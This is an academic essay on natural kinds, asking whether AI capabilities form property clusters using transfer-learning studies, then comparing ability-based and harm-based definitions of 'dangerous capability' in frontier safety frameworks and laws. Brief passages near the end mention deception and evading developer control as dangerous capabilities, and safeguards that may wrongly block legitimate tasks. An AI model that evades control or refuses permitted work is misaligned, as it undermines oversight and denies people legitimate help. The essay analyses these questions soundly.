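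A record can also be an accident. *Natural Kindness* (Slater 2015) discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of a roulette wheel that lands on red fifty times in a row. Anyone who knows the wheel is unbiased has no reason to expect red on the next spin. The inference about beryllium seems better because something connects being beryllium with melting at that temperature. Theories of natural kinds differ on what this connection has to be.

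### Essences and mechanisms

Essentialists hold that every natural kind has a set of properties that all its members have and nothing else has. Most add that this is true by necessity, and many also require the properties to be intrinsic and microscopic. Electrons fit this description well. They all have the same mass, charge and spin, and anything with those three properties is an electron.

Species do not fit essentialism well. Having four legs isn't essential to being a horse, since some horses have three, and biologists don't think that each species has its own genetic sequence. Common descent might define a species, but it is a relation to other organisms, not an intrinsic property. Khalidi objects that essentialism relies on tradition and intuition to exclude most scientific categories, and that it doesn't explain why essential properties occur together. His first objection is stronger,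 because he admits that his own theory also can't explain why an electron's mass, charge and spin occur together.

In the late 1980s Richard Boyd proposed a looser account, on which many natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters. Homeostasis is the process by which a system keeps itself steady, as the body does with its temperature. A homeostatic property cluster has three parts:

1. Some properties tend to occur together, although a member can lack some of them.
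2. A mechanism makes them occur together.
3. Because of that mechanism, we can successfully infer some of the properties from others.

de Canson (2026), in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, applies this account to multiple sclerosis. Immune cells damage myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres, and signal for more immune cells to join them. This leaves plaques that impair signalling in the nerves. Plaques on the optic nerve cause loss of vision, plaques in the brain or spinal cord show up on scans, and many patients improve on drugs that suppress the immune system. Patients differ in their symptoms, but a doctor who finds several of the typical signs has reason to expect the others.

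"Fever of unknown origin", by contrast, groups patients who share only a symptom. De Canson concludes that it isn't a real disease category, but stresses that the patients are still ill.

Boyd also allowed properties to support one another directly, with no underlying mechanism. Most later philosophers have ignored this option and treated the mechanism as central to the theory, which made it an obvious target for criticism.

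### Choosing a mechanism

If mechanisms define kinds, then we should classify by mechanism. Schizophrenia would be two disorders if it turned out to have two mechanisms, and major and minor depression would be one disorder if they had the same one. Craver, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, objects that human conventions partly determine which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where a mechanism begins and ends. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, divide the objection into three problems:

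- Many factors influence how a mechanism behaves, and somebody has to decide which of them are parts of it and which belong to its surroundings.
- In enough detail, no two patients have the same mechanism, while in a sufficiently vague description, patients with quite different diseases do.
- Causes and clusters don't always match one to one. People can catch HIV in several ways and develop the same symptoms, while syphilis can lead to different late-stage illnesses. Classifying by origin therefore gives different categories from classifying by what is now going on in the body.

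Slater also reports Craver's worry about a regress. On Boyd's account, liver cells in two people are the same kind of cell because the same kind of mechanism maintains them. But then we need to know what makes two mechanisms the same kind, and appealing to a further mechanism raises the same question again.

Khalidi replies to such arguments that our interests can lead us to real divisions without creating them. Someone trying to prevent HIV infections needs to distinguish the ways people catch the virus, while someone treating patients needs to know what the virus does in the body, and both distinctions are real. Khalidi successfully defends realism this way, but gives up the idea of a single correct classification, which is what Craver's objection threatens.

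Khalidi also replaces mechanisms with something broader, defining kinds as nodes in causal networks, meaning properties or sets of properties that cause many others. This definition covers chemical elements, which don't have working parts as a clock does. Onishi and Serpico argue that all three problems return. Gold's behavior depends on both its atomic number and its temperature. A causal diagram could include temperature as part of the node or as a background condition, and the number of kinds would depend on that choice.

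They conclude that human interests are an unavoidable part of any account of natural kinds. That seems right, but a classification that depends on our interests need not be arbitrary. A doctor can choose to classify patients by which drug will help them, but she can't choose which patients respond.

### Stability without a mechanism

Slater would drop the mechanism from the definition. He argues that having a mechanism isn't enough, because mechanisms can be unreliable. A thermostat, for example, can't keep a room at a steady temperature if bad wiring cuts its power.

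He also argues that a cluster doesn't need a mechanism, since it can be reliable simply because nothing disturbs it. The important property is one he calls cliquish stability, which he illustrates with five friends who go everywhere together. If you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there as well, though the group may leave at any moment.

Suppose a kind has the properties P, Q, R, S and T. For many smaller groups of these properties, such as P, Q and R, having the group must make it probable that a thing has all five. These connections must also be robust, meaning they would still hold if circumstances were different. Slater requires them to survive only changes that are consistent with the connections themselves and with the laws of nature, and that are relevant to the field in question. For example, an emergency doctor needs to know what would have happened if the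 ambulance had come sooner, but not what would have happened if humans had evolved differently.

A set of properties can therefore be a natural kind for one field and not for another. Slater accepts this and adds that researchers can still be wrong about whether the properties cluster stably enough for their purposes.

Onishi and Serpico find this account too thin, because some scientific inferences depend on the underlying process. In one of Slater's own examples, the properties of a type of cell may go together reliably in the body but not in a Petri dish. Someone who has only seen them together in bodies can't tell what will happen in the dish, but someone who knows the mechanism and the conditions it needs can make a good guess. In reply to a similar worry, Slater says that finding a mechanism may be an important part of finding out whether a cluster is stable. This is consistent with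 his account, but it means that a cluster with no known mechanism is a poor guide to unfamiliar conditions.

### Many real classifications

John Dupré, who calls his view promiscuous realism, goes furthest in accepting that different purposes call for different categories. In one of his examples, botanists put onions and garlic in the lily family, but people who buy lilies don't count onions among them. Dupré thinks both ways of sorting plants can reflect real similarities, and that we don't have to give up either one for the other.

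Such classifications often cut across each other. An owl belongs with hens if we sort animals by ancestry, and with bats if we sort them by when they are active. The first grouping supports inferences about anatomy, and the second supports inferences about behaviour.

A view that allows many overlapping kinds can still exclude some groupings, despite the usual complaint that it lets in everything. Round and green things, for example, have nothing else in common. Philosophers disagree more seriously about whose purposes count. Khalidi agrees that there are many overlapping kinds, but he looks for them in classifications that aim at knowledge and is wary of those people adopt for convenience. Dupré is more willing to take the categories of cooks and gardeners seriously.

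### A species, a diagnosis and a weed

Two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, look so similar that biologists at first thought they were physically identical, but they don't interbreed. An essentialist would struggle to find an intrinsic property shared by all members of one species and none of the other. Boyd can say that each species keeps its typical properties because its members exchange genes and face similar selection pressures.

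But interbreeding can't explain what the two species have in common, and the whole *Drosophila* genus is also a plausible natural kind. According to Slater, some inherited traits persist because nothing has disrupted them. He also points out that natural selection can make members of a species less alike, for example by favouring birds with either short or long beaks over those in between. An ecologist who studies these birds for a few years can still rely on their typical properties. Species fit Slater's account slightly better than Boyd's, though many philosophers and biologists regard a species as a single historical individual rather than a kind.

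Psychiatric diagnoses are harder to classify. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (Kendler, Zachar and Craver, 2010) considers four answers to the question in its title. It rejects the view that disorders have essences, since they have many causes and vague boundaries. It also rejects the view that culture alone defines disorders, since that view leaves out physiological mechanisms shared across cultures. A third option is to treat diagnoses as practical categories without asking whether they are real, but such categories need not reflect shared causes.

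Kendler and colleagues prefer a version of Boyd's account in which mechanisms at several levels reinforce one another and produce the main features of a disorder. In depression, for example, poor sleep might worsen mood, and low mood might make it harder to sleep. Some patients would be typical cases and others marginal ones. Craver is an author of both this proposal and the objection to Boyd, but the two are compatible, because the causes of a disorder can be real even if we draw the boundaries between diagnoses partly to suit our purposes.

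This describes what a diagnosis would have to be like to pick out a kind, but it doesn't show that any current diagnosis does. Depression and anxiety overlap heavily, and de Canson allows that they may turn out not to be separate kinds. In that case the real disorders would be different from the ones doctors now diagnose. Slater could more readily accept depression as a kind, if some of its features reliably predict the rest.

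A weed is a plant that grows where somebody doesn't want it. The same poppy can be a weed in a wheat field and a flower in a garden, so being a weed isn't intrinsic to the plant. The definition also includes nothing that would hold a cluster of properties together, and it covers an unwanted oak seedling as well as a dandelion.

Yet many of the plants that farmers call weeds tend to grow fast, produce a lot of seeds and do well in disturbed soil, because ploughing and weeding kill off plants without these traits. "Plants adapted to disturbed ground" could therefore be a property cluster in Boyd's sense, with farming as part of the mechanism. This cluster overlaps with "unwanted plants", but it includes some plants that people like and leaves out the oak seedling. Dupré could defend the gardener's category as useful for gardening, but it supports few inferences about a plant beyond the fact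 that someone wants to remove it.

A category that people defined for a purpose may or may not be arbitrary, depending on what else its members have in common.

### Quantities and kinds

Finding a factor doesn't establish that there is a kind. A factor is a quantity that individuals can have more or less of, while a kind is a category that they either belong to or don't, even if there are borderline cases.

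A quantity can be real even if a threshold on it doesn't mark a natural division. Blood pressure, for example, is a real quantity with known causes, and it is projectable, since people with higher blood pressure are more likely to have strokes. Doctors diagnose hypertension above a certain threshold, but people just above it are hardly different from people just below it. Khalidi makes a related point about mass. Having mass at all may define a kind, because all objects with mass attract one another, but having a mass of exactly one kilogram does not.

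Borsboom and colleagues noted that the same correlations can fit either continuous quantities or separate types. Suppose a zoologist measures the wings, legs, beaks and tails of birds on two islands. One island has a single species whose members vary continuously in overall size. The other has two species, one much larger than the other, and within each species the measurements are unrelated. The measurements from both islands can have the same correlations and fit a one-factor model equally well. Pooling two generations of AI models can create a strong general factor in the same way.

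The zoologist has to look at individual birds to tell the islands apart. On the second island, the birds fall into two groups by size, with few in between. This gap is evidence of two kinds, but it could also appear if the zoologist happened to miss the medium-sized birds.

A kind can also exist without a factor, because a property that doesn't vary among its members, such as the charge of electrons, produces no correlations.

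### Four tests for a property cluster

Taken together, these accounts suggest four tests for anyone who claims that a category is a property cluster:

1. Its properties occur together more often than they would by chance, and not only because someone picked out cases that have them all.
2. A mechanism keeps the properties together.
3. When something disturbs one of the properties, either that property recovers or the others change with it.
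4. Some of the properties allow successful inferences to the others in cases that played no part in defining the category.

Co-occurrence alone isn't enough. Fifty reds in a row on a roulette wheel form a striking pattern, but nothing sustains it and it doesn't help anyone predict the next spin. The third test is useful because it can reveal a connection before anyone understands the mechanism. If a drug stops immune cells from attacking myelin, a patient with multiple sclerosis should develop fewer new plaques and fewer new symptoms. If only the scans improved, doctors would have reason to doubt that the plaques and symptoms were as closely connected as they had thought.

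Slater would drop the second test. He would also relax the third, because he doesn't require individuals to keep or regain their properties. A protein can lose its typical properties when it gets too hot and still have belonged to a natural kind. But he would insist that the connections between the properties hold across the changes that matter to the field. If a thorough search showed that there was no mechanism, this would count heavily against a property cluster on the usual reading of Boyd, but Slater could still accept the cluster if it passed the other tests.

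## Whether AI capabilities form property clusters

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply Boyd's account to AI. Reynolds argues that general intelligence, in people and perhaps in machines, is a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that keep them together when something disturbs them.

The argument starts from human test scores. People who reason well tend to have good working memory, and factor analysis describes this pattern without explaining what maintains it. Reynolds's explanation is that people compensate. Someone whose working memory suffers under stress can pay closer attention or rely more on what they already know. If intelligence works like this, one round of testing can measure the abilities but can't show whether anything holds them together. Reynolds would therefore have evaluators disturb a model in three ways and test it again:

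- **Delays:** repeat the tests after 24 hours, 72 hours and 7 days, in new sessions that contain nothing from the earlier ones.
- **Loss of support:** cut the amount of text the model can take in to 10% of the maximum, switch off its document search, or give it weaker tools.
- **Unfamiliar conditions:** reword the questions, add noise, or ask the model to apply mathematical reasoning to literary analysis.

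Three indices, each from 0 to 1, summarise the results. Profile stability is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the average correlation between the model's scores in ten areas before and after a disturbance. Durable learning is the share of newly taught material that the model still knows after a delay. Error decay measures whether mistakes become rarer over about five attempts with feedback. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three, so one very low index greatly reduces it.

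The profile index has a flaw. A new profile completely unrelated to the old one has a correlation of 0 with it and scores 0.5, but Reynolds describes a value near 0.5 as halfway to random reorganisation.

### Stability without repair

A more serious problem is that most language models have fixed parameters after release. In a clean session, such a model is exactly as able after a week as on the first day. It also keeps nothing people taught it in earlier conversations, unless it has a separate memory tool. It would therefore score 1 for profile stability after a delay and about 0 for durable learning. However well it reasoned, its overall score would be about 0.01 even with 0.9 for error decay (Reynolds sets a minimum of one millionth for each index).

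Reynolds predicts that models with poor durable learning will lose more of their reasoning performance over 72 hours than models that retain what they learn. Fixed models should be counterexamples, since they retain nothing they learn but their reasoning performance doesn't decline. Such counterexamples would mean, by Reynolds's own criterion, that the account is wrong about how memory supports reasoning.

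A fixed model's abilities persist like the text of a printed book. If an ability is damaged, no obvious process in the model restores it. This is stability without homeostasis, which might meet Slater's criteria but not Boyd's on the usual reading. Reynolds acknowledges that the proposal still lacks the perturbation experiments on AI systems that it needs.

Error correction is the best candidate for a stabilising process inside a fixed model. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) trained models to use a teacher's comments on mathematics problems. The models then made better use of comments on programming problems, although their first attempts were no better than before. This skill carries over from one subject to another, but it only repairs answers. It can't restore a lost ability, such as algebra, because the model no longer has that ability to draw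 on.

One could also reject Reynolds's decision to assess a single model. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) argues that intelligence belongs to agents in contexts, because what an agent can do always depends partly on its surroundings. On that view, a model with a memory tool is a valid unit to assess, and it might well pass the durable learning test. But its abilities would then belong to the combination, so an evaluator couldn't attribute them to the same model in another product.

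### What else could hold the abilities together

On Boyd's account, the mechanism that keeps a kind's properties together can lie outside its individual members. Natural selection, for example, acts on populations and helps keep a species' traits together. Training and developers' choices could similarly help keep language models' capabilities together.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to imitate worked solutions, first made models worse in other subjects when the solutions were long, but that with more training they recovered and then improved. This depended on good solutions and a capable starting model. The models' safety got worse even as their reasoning improved.

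Training on one subject can also weaken a model's ability in another. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own answers are correct. After training on science, their model scored 38.3% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Further training on mathematics lowered this to 25.4%, but training on mathematics first and science second gave 40.8%. In another comparison, a model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 27.0% in science and 63.8% in logic, while one trained on a mix of all three scored 40.0% and 95.4%.

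Whether the abilities stay together therefore depends heavily on the developer's plan. Developers can train on a mix of subjects, watch for falling scores and hold back a model that has become worse at coding. These steps could sustain a cluster across many releases, much as breeders keep the traits of a breed together. A cluster sustained this way fits Epoch AI's "contingent" world better than its "deep" one. It may not hold in a model that someone downloads and trains for a single purpose, because that person is no longer taking the steps that kept the abilities together.

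### What mathematics training changes

Several teams have now trained models on one subject and tested them on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) began by testing more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved similarly in other areas.

These models differed in many respects, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems, one by imitating a larger model's solutions and another by reinforcement learning. Each figure below is an average over four tests.

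| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores they list average 51.0.)

The two methods raised mathematics scores by similar amounts, but one raised the average on other language tasks by 7.6 points and the other lowered it by 24.5. The gains in other reasoning are also less broad than they look, because both methods raised the score on one planning test, ACPBench, by more than 50 points from the original model's 10.7%. The original model's low score suggests it often failed to give an answer in the expected form. Without ACPBench, the average gain in other reasoning is 9.5 points for reinforcement learning and 0.9 for imitation.

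Even scores on mathematics tests didn't rise or fall together. Imitation raised the score on AIME 2024, a competition exam, from 13.0% to 52.0%, but lowered the score on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, from 27.9% to 25.0%.

Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning transfers well and imitation doesn't, but later work complicates this. A short experiment will underestimate how well imitation transfers if performance in other subjects dips before it recovers. Results also depend on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on about 48,000 problems from the same collection. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved Qwen's coding without improving everything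 else.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. In a simplified mathematical version of this idea, training keeps the strategies that the training problems favour most, in the same proportions to one another, and drops the others. Suppose a model approaches a new kind of problem with algebra 50% of the time, a diagram 30% of the time and exhaustive search 20% of the time, and training keeps only the first two. The model will then use a diagram 37.5% of the time (0.3/0.8), so its success rate can rise from 30% to 37.5% if the problem needs a diagram. Its success rate falls from 20% to zero if the problem needs exhaustive search.

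The same training can therefore help one task and harm another without changing a general ability. As evidence, Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen 240 questions and compared 16 answers per question from before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy absent from the model's original 16 answers to that question. Some of these strategies may be new to the model, though a rare strategy could easily fail to appear in 16 attempts.

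### Four subjects

Yang and colleagues provide the best test of whether gains spread as we would expect from a common cause. They trained each copy of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, then tested it on all four. "Logic" means puzzles about who is lying, and "puzzles" covers 36 other types of puzzle. The table gives the gain in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
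|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Mathematics scores rose by at least 18 points whatever the model trained on, while puzzle scores hardly rose without puzzle training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's original training included a lot of mathematics, so almost any practice at solving problems helped it use that knowledge.

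Science training helped mathematics more than puzzle training did, but helped logic less. If one general ability explained the spillover, whichever training raised it more should have helped every other subject more. Yang and colleagues report only one run for each subject, so the small difference in mathematics could be due to chance, though the difference in logic is less likely to be.

The science column also overstates transfer. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, but the untrained model scored between 8% and 11%. Mathematics training raised its score to 19.6% and logic training to 21.5%, both still below guessing. The model may have learned little more than to finish its answers properly.

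*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained small models to match a stronger teacher on the small models' own answers. Training on questions about code or science generally improved their mathematics, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions. The small models may have been picking up the teacher's general way of working, which it shows on any question. If so, an experimenter who looked only at the subjects would wrongly conclude that learning science had made the models better at mathematics.

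### A causal order among abilities

Retraining models is expensive, so Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, 2025) tried to infer causes from the existing scores of more than 1,500 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their analysis gives three latent capabilities in a causal order, in which general problem-solving affects instruction following and both affect advanced mathematics.

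The method compares models that share a base model, such as Llama-3-8B, so that a strong base can't create the correlations. It then uses the differences between four such families to recover the capabilities. This requires three main assumptions:

1. Within each family, every capability is a weighted sum of the capabilities before it in the order, plus an influence of its own. The weights can differ between families.
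2. These separate influences are independent of one another.
3. Benchmark scores are weighted sums of the capabilities, with the same weights in every family.

The second assumption would fail if people who fine-tune models usually trained them for both instruction following and mathematics. The third is a form of measurement invariance, and it would fail if one model family had been trained on more of a benchmark's questions than another.

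Even if all three hold, the data don't fully determine the capabilities. Jin and colleagues note that one can replace a later capability with a mixture of itself and earlier ones, adjust the causal weights, and fit the scores equally well. So for any single family, one can choose mixtures that remove all the causal arrows. The evidence for the order comes from differences between families, and it is little help in estimating how strongly one capability affects another within a family.

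The order also depends partly on which model families are included. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, the first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. The link from instruction following to mathematics was more robust. They tested it directly by training three models on about 500 instruction-following examples, and scores on hard mathematics rose by what they call a "non-negligible" amount.

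This evidence is useful because it comes from an intervention, though a small one. Jin and colleagues infer that some apparent progress in mathematics may be progress in following instructions, as process overlap would predict. But following instructions can't be a strict bottleneck, because in Huan and colleagues' experiment, imitation lowered the score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, from 69.2% to 42.3% while mathematics scores rose by 22 points.

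### Shared parts inside the model

Shared internal components could explain why abilities improve together. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that alter components, because a component can be active during a task without contributing to it. Li and Subramani ran such experiments, and their results suggested that tasks share many large components, though individual neurons were much more specialised.

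*H-Probes* (2026) looked for something closer to a component of reasoning and found directions in models' internal activity that encode the structure of a tree diagram, such as an item's depth and the distance between two items. Similar signals appeared when models solved grade-school word problems, and removing them gave some evidence that the models were using them. But the trees were small, and the paper warns that removing a direction may also disturb other information correlated with it.

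Neither experiment chose its tasks from a factor analysis, so neither shows that a statistical factor matches a set of components. A more direct experiment would start with several benchmarks that load on a "reasoning" factor and a few that don't. Researchers would find the components that matter for one of the reasoning benchmarks, switch them off, and check whether scores fall more on the other benchmarks with higher loadings. They would have to repeat this with components that matter for a benchmark outside the factor, since removing almost any important component might lower scores on all the benchmarks.

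### Uneven profiles

Reynolds points out that many current models score near 0% for storing new long-term memories while doing well in other areas. This is compatible with the positive correlations between benchmarks, since a test on which every model scores zero can't affect them. "General capability" can therefore look very general in a factor analysis even if all the models lack an ability central to human intelligence.

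Unevenness matters more for inference. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They cite their own tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

Reinforcement learning is a plausible explanation for the gap, because it works best when a computer can check the answers. If so, the gap comes partly from what developers can easily train, and it could shrink if they find good ways to reward open-ended work. A few rejected papers show that high scores on verifiable tasks don't guarantee success at research, but the two could still be related across models, since a better model may still write a better paper. The transfer experiments mostly measured tasks with checkable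 answers, so they can't settle how far ability carries over to open-ended work.

### How general capability and reasoning do on the four tests

| Test | General capability | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Do the properties occur together? | Yes, across released models | Yes, but reasoning tests agree with knowledge tests about as well as with one another |
| Does a mechanism keep them together? | Partly, through developers' choices across releases | Possibly, through shared components, but nobody has shown that these are specific to reasoning |
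| Does a change in one spread, or does the lost ability recover? | Only sometimes, and often unevenly | Sometimes, depending on the training method and the starting model |
| Do they support inference to new cases? | Yes, for similar models and checkable tasks | Yes, but with little advantage over general capability |

General capability is a loose cluster across the whole population of released models. It may be stable enough to count as a kind on Slater's account for someone forecasting the next ordinary release, but it isn't for a developer deciding what to train, because the connections between abilities change with the training. Reasoning is a weaker candidate for a kind, since it adds little beyond general capability and its supposed parts respond differently to the same training.

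A narrower construct can do better, but choosing a narrower subject isn't enough. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) offers some support for mathematics as a construct. Training a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements raised its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 13% to 65%. But mathematics scores also rose after training on logic or science, so the gain may not reflect anything specifically mathematical. A construct can also be too narrow. Training on similar puzzles raised the model's score on Yang and colleagues' logic test from 21% to 98%, but we can infer little else from this ability.

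The more promising constructs describe what a model does regardless of subject. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) divides reasoning into calculation, simulation, enumeration, recalling facts and diagnosing errors, and reports that imitation and reinforcement learning affect these differently. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that strong models trained on a toy arithmetic game learned to backtrack and could do so on other tasks, while weaker ones only learned to write longer answers. Backtracking and learning from feedback both carry over to new subjects, as we would expect of a property cluster. Researchers still need to show that models with one of these habits tend to have the others, and that removing a habit harms the tasks that depend on it.

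## Defining dangerous capability by ability or by harm

Developers and governments reserve the term "dangerous capability" for abilities that call for safeguards. Backtracking and learning from feedback help with almost any long task, including harmful ones, but nobody would restrict a model just for having them. The term groups abilities by the need for safeguards, much as "weed" groups plants by being unwanted, so the abilities may have little else in common. Some definitions are based on ability and others on harm, and the same model can count as dangerous under only one of them.

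### What each definition measures

An ability-indexed definition counts a capability as dangerous because the model can do specified tasks at a specified level. Model *m* has the capability if

*P(m, T, e) ≥ t*

where *P* is its success rate, *T* is the set of tasks, *e* is the testing conditions (such as prompts, tools and the number of attempts) and *t* is the threshold. For example, a model might qualify if it can exploit at least half of a set of software flaws without human help. Nothing in the formula refers to who will use the model or what they will do with it.

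A harm-indexed definition counts a capability as dangerous because of its expected contribution to a specified harm. The model qualifies if

*E(H | m available, w) − E(H | m unavailable, w) ≥ h*

where *H* is the amount of harm, *h* is the threshold, and *w* is the rest of the world, including users, other tools and defences.

Suppose some attackers want to break into computers that all run the same program. The model's expected contribution to their damage is roughly

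*N(p₁ − p₀)vL*

where *N* is the number of attackers, *p₁* and *p₀* are their chances of building a working attack with and without the model, *v* is the share of computers that are still vulnerable, and *L* is the loss from an attack if every computer is vulnerable. With 200 attackers, chances of 30% and 10%, half the computers vulnerable and a loss of $1 million, the contribution is $20 million. The model's skill affects only *p₁*, and even that depends partly on the attackers.

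### The wording of frameworks and laws

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, weapons acquisition and long-horizon planning. It defines them by what a model can do, such as finding vulnerabilities in computer systems and writing code to exploit them, rather than by the harm that could result.

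Their rule for applying the list refers to harm. They would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities "would be sufficient for extreme harm", assuming that somebody misuses them or that the model uses them harmfully by itself. This assumption removes people's intentions from the definition, but whether capabilities are sufficient still depends on defences. Skills that are sufficient to shut down a power grid today may not be after engineers rebuild its control system.

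OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mixes the two kinds of definition more openly. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it has a plausible route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable in advance through capability tests, impossible to cause in the same way with older tools, and either immediate or irremediable. Persuasion was on Shevlane and colleagues' list, but it doesn't meet these criteria, so OpenAI deals with it elsewhere. The disagreement is about the harm persuasion could do, and both documents could be describing the same skill.

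For each area it tracks, OpenAI sets a "High" threshold and a more serious "Critical" one. Several of these thresholds describe uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use.

| Area and level | What the model must do | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Uplift |
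| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process using laboratory equipment without human help | Uplift or ability |
| Cybersecurity, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks" to larger-scale operations through automation | Ability, described partly by its effect |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | Ability |
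| AI self-improvement, High | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Uplift |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | Work as a superhuman researcher, or speed up progress fivefold for several months | Ability or effect |

OpenAI lists a harm next to each threshold. For the High level in biology and chemistry, the harm is more likely and more frequent terrorist attacks with known agents. OpenAI uses the harm to justify the threshold and tests ability or uplift to decide whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI may change these definitions, because it announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

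Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from "the high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models". It defines capability levels for models without additional mitigations, so adding a safeguard doesn't change a model's level. But harm influences where the levels are set. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had sharpened its definitions of "critical" levels to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, describes a general pattern of setting thresholds at which particular capabilities "would pose severe risk".

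Anthropic's policy has moved closer to defining dangerous capability by harm. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, covers industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance in its main sections, and puts its notes on safety levels in an appendix. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk report can take users and defences into account, though it still needs evidence of what the model can do.

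Laws also combine the two kinds of definition. The EU's AI Act picks out models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but defines systemic risk by effects on areas such as public health and safety. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly has developers define risk tiers by capability, but describes the risks as harms, such as making it easier for malicious people to build and use weapons.

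California's SB 53, also from 2025, starts from harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But the incident must also involve particular behaviour by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon or evading its developer's control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly refers to "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm".

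### The case for each

The main advantage of an ability-indexed definition is that developers can test the model by itself before anyone else uses it. Other evaluators can repeat the test, and nobody has to estimate the probability of an attack that has never happened. Speed also matters because companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

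The drawback is that such definitions also cover harmless uses. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the model's safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Better filters could prevent some of these mistakes, but a filter that sees only the request can't distinguish an attacker from a defender when both ask for exactly the same analysis.

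Definitions based on ability also miss harm that people do with a model's ordinary skills. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left generally useful abilities, such as understanding text and browsing the internet, off their list of dangerous capabilities. A fraudster could use a model that writes friendly messages in forty languages to contact a million people, but adding that ability to the list would make almost every chatbot count as dangerous.

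A definition based on harm handles both problems better in principle, because it counts the damage from fraud and doesn't count legitimate security work. In practice, a developer rarely knows how many people will attempt a serious crime or how well other organisations will defend themselves. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose optimistic estimates, which outsiders will find hard to check. A model could also suddenly count as dangerous because another organisation's defences failed.

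### Patches, defenders and combinations of models

Suppose the maker of the program in the earlier example releases a patch, and the share of vulnerable computers falls from 50% to 5%. The model's expected contribution drops from $20 million to $2 million, although its success rate on the original test stays the same. Similarly, if a vaccine makes nearly everyone immune to a virus, knowing how to make the virus contributes much less to expected deaths.

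A patch can remove a danger that a model posed without changing the model, just as changing a lock stops an old key from opening the door. But the patch fixes only one flaw, and a model that is good at finding flaws in general can look for others. The effect of patching is therefore a good objection to a narrow ability-indexed definition, such as "can exploit this flaw", but a weak one to a definition that covers many kinds of flaws.

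Defences can also lapse. Some people never install the patch, and immunity can fade. If the developer has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone run it), nobody can recall every copy if defences later fail. This is a reason to record the ability even while the expected harm is low.

The same skill can also prevent harm. Suppose a model helps security researchers find a serious flaw in a programming language that millions of websites run on. The language's developers can then release a fix. But if attackers learn of the flaw before most websites have installed the fix, they can use the same model to break into those that haven't.

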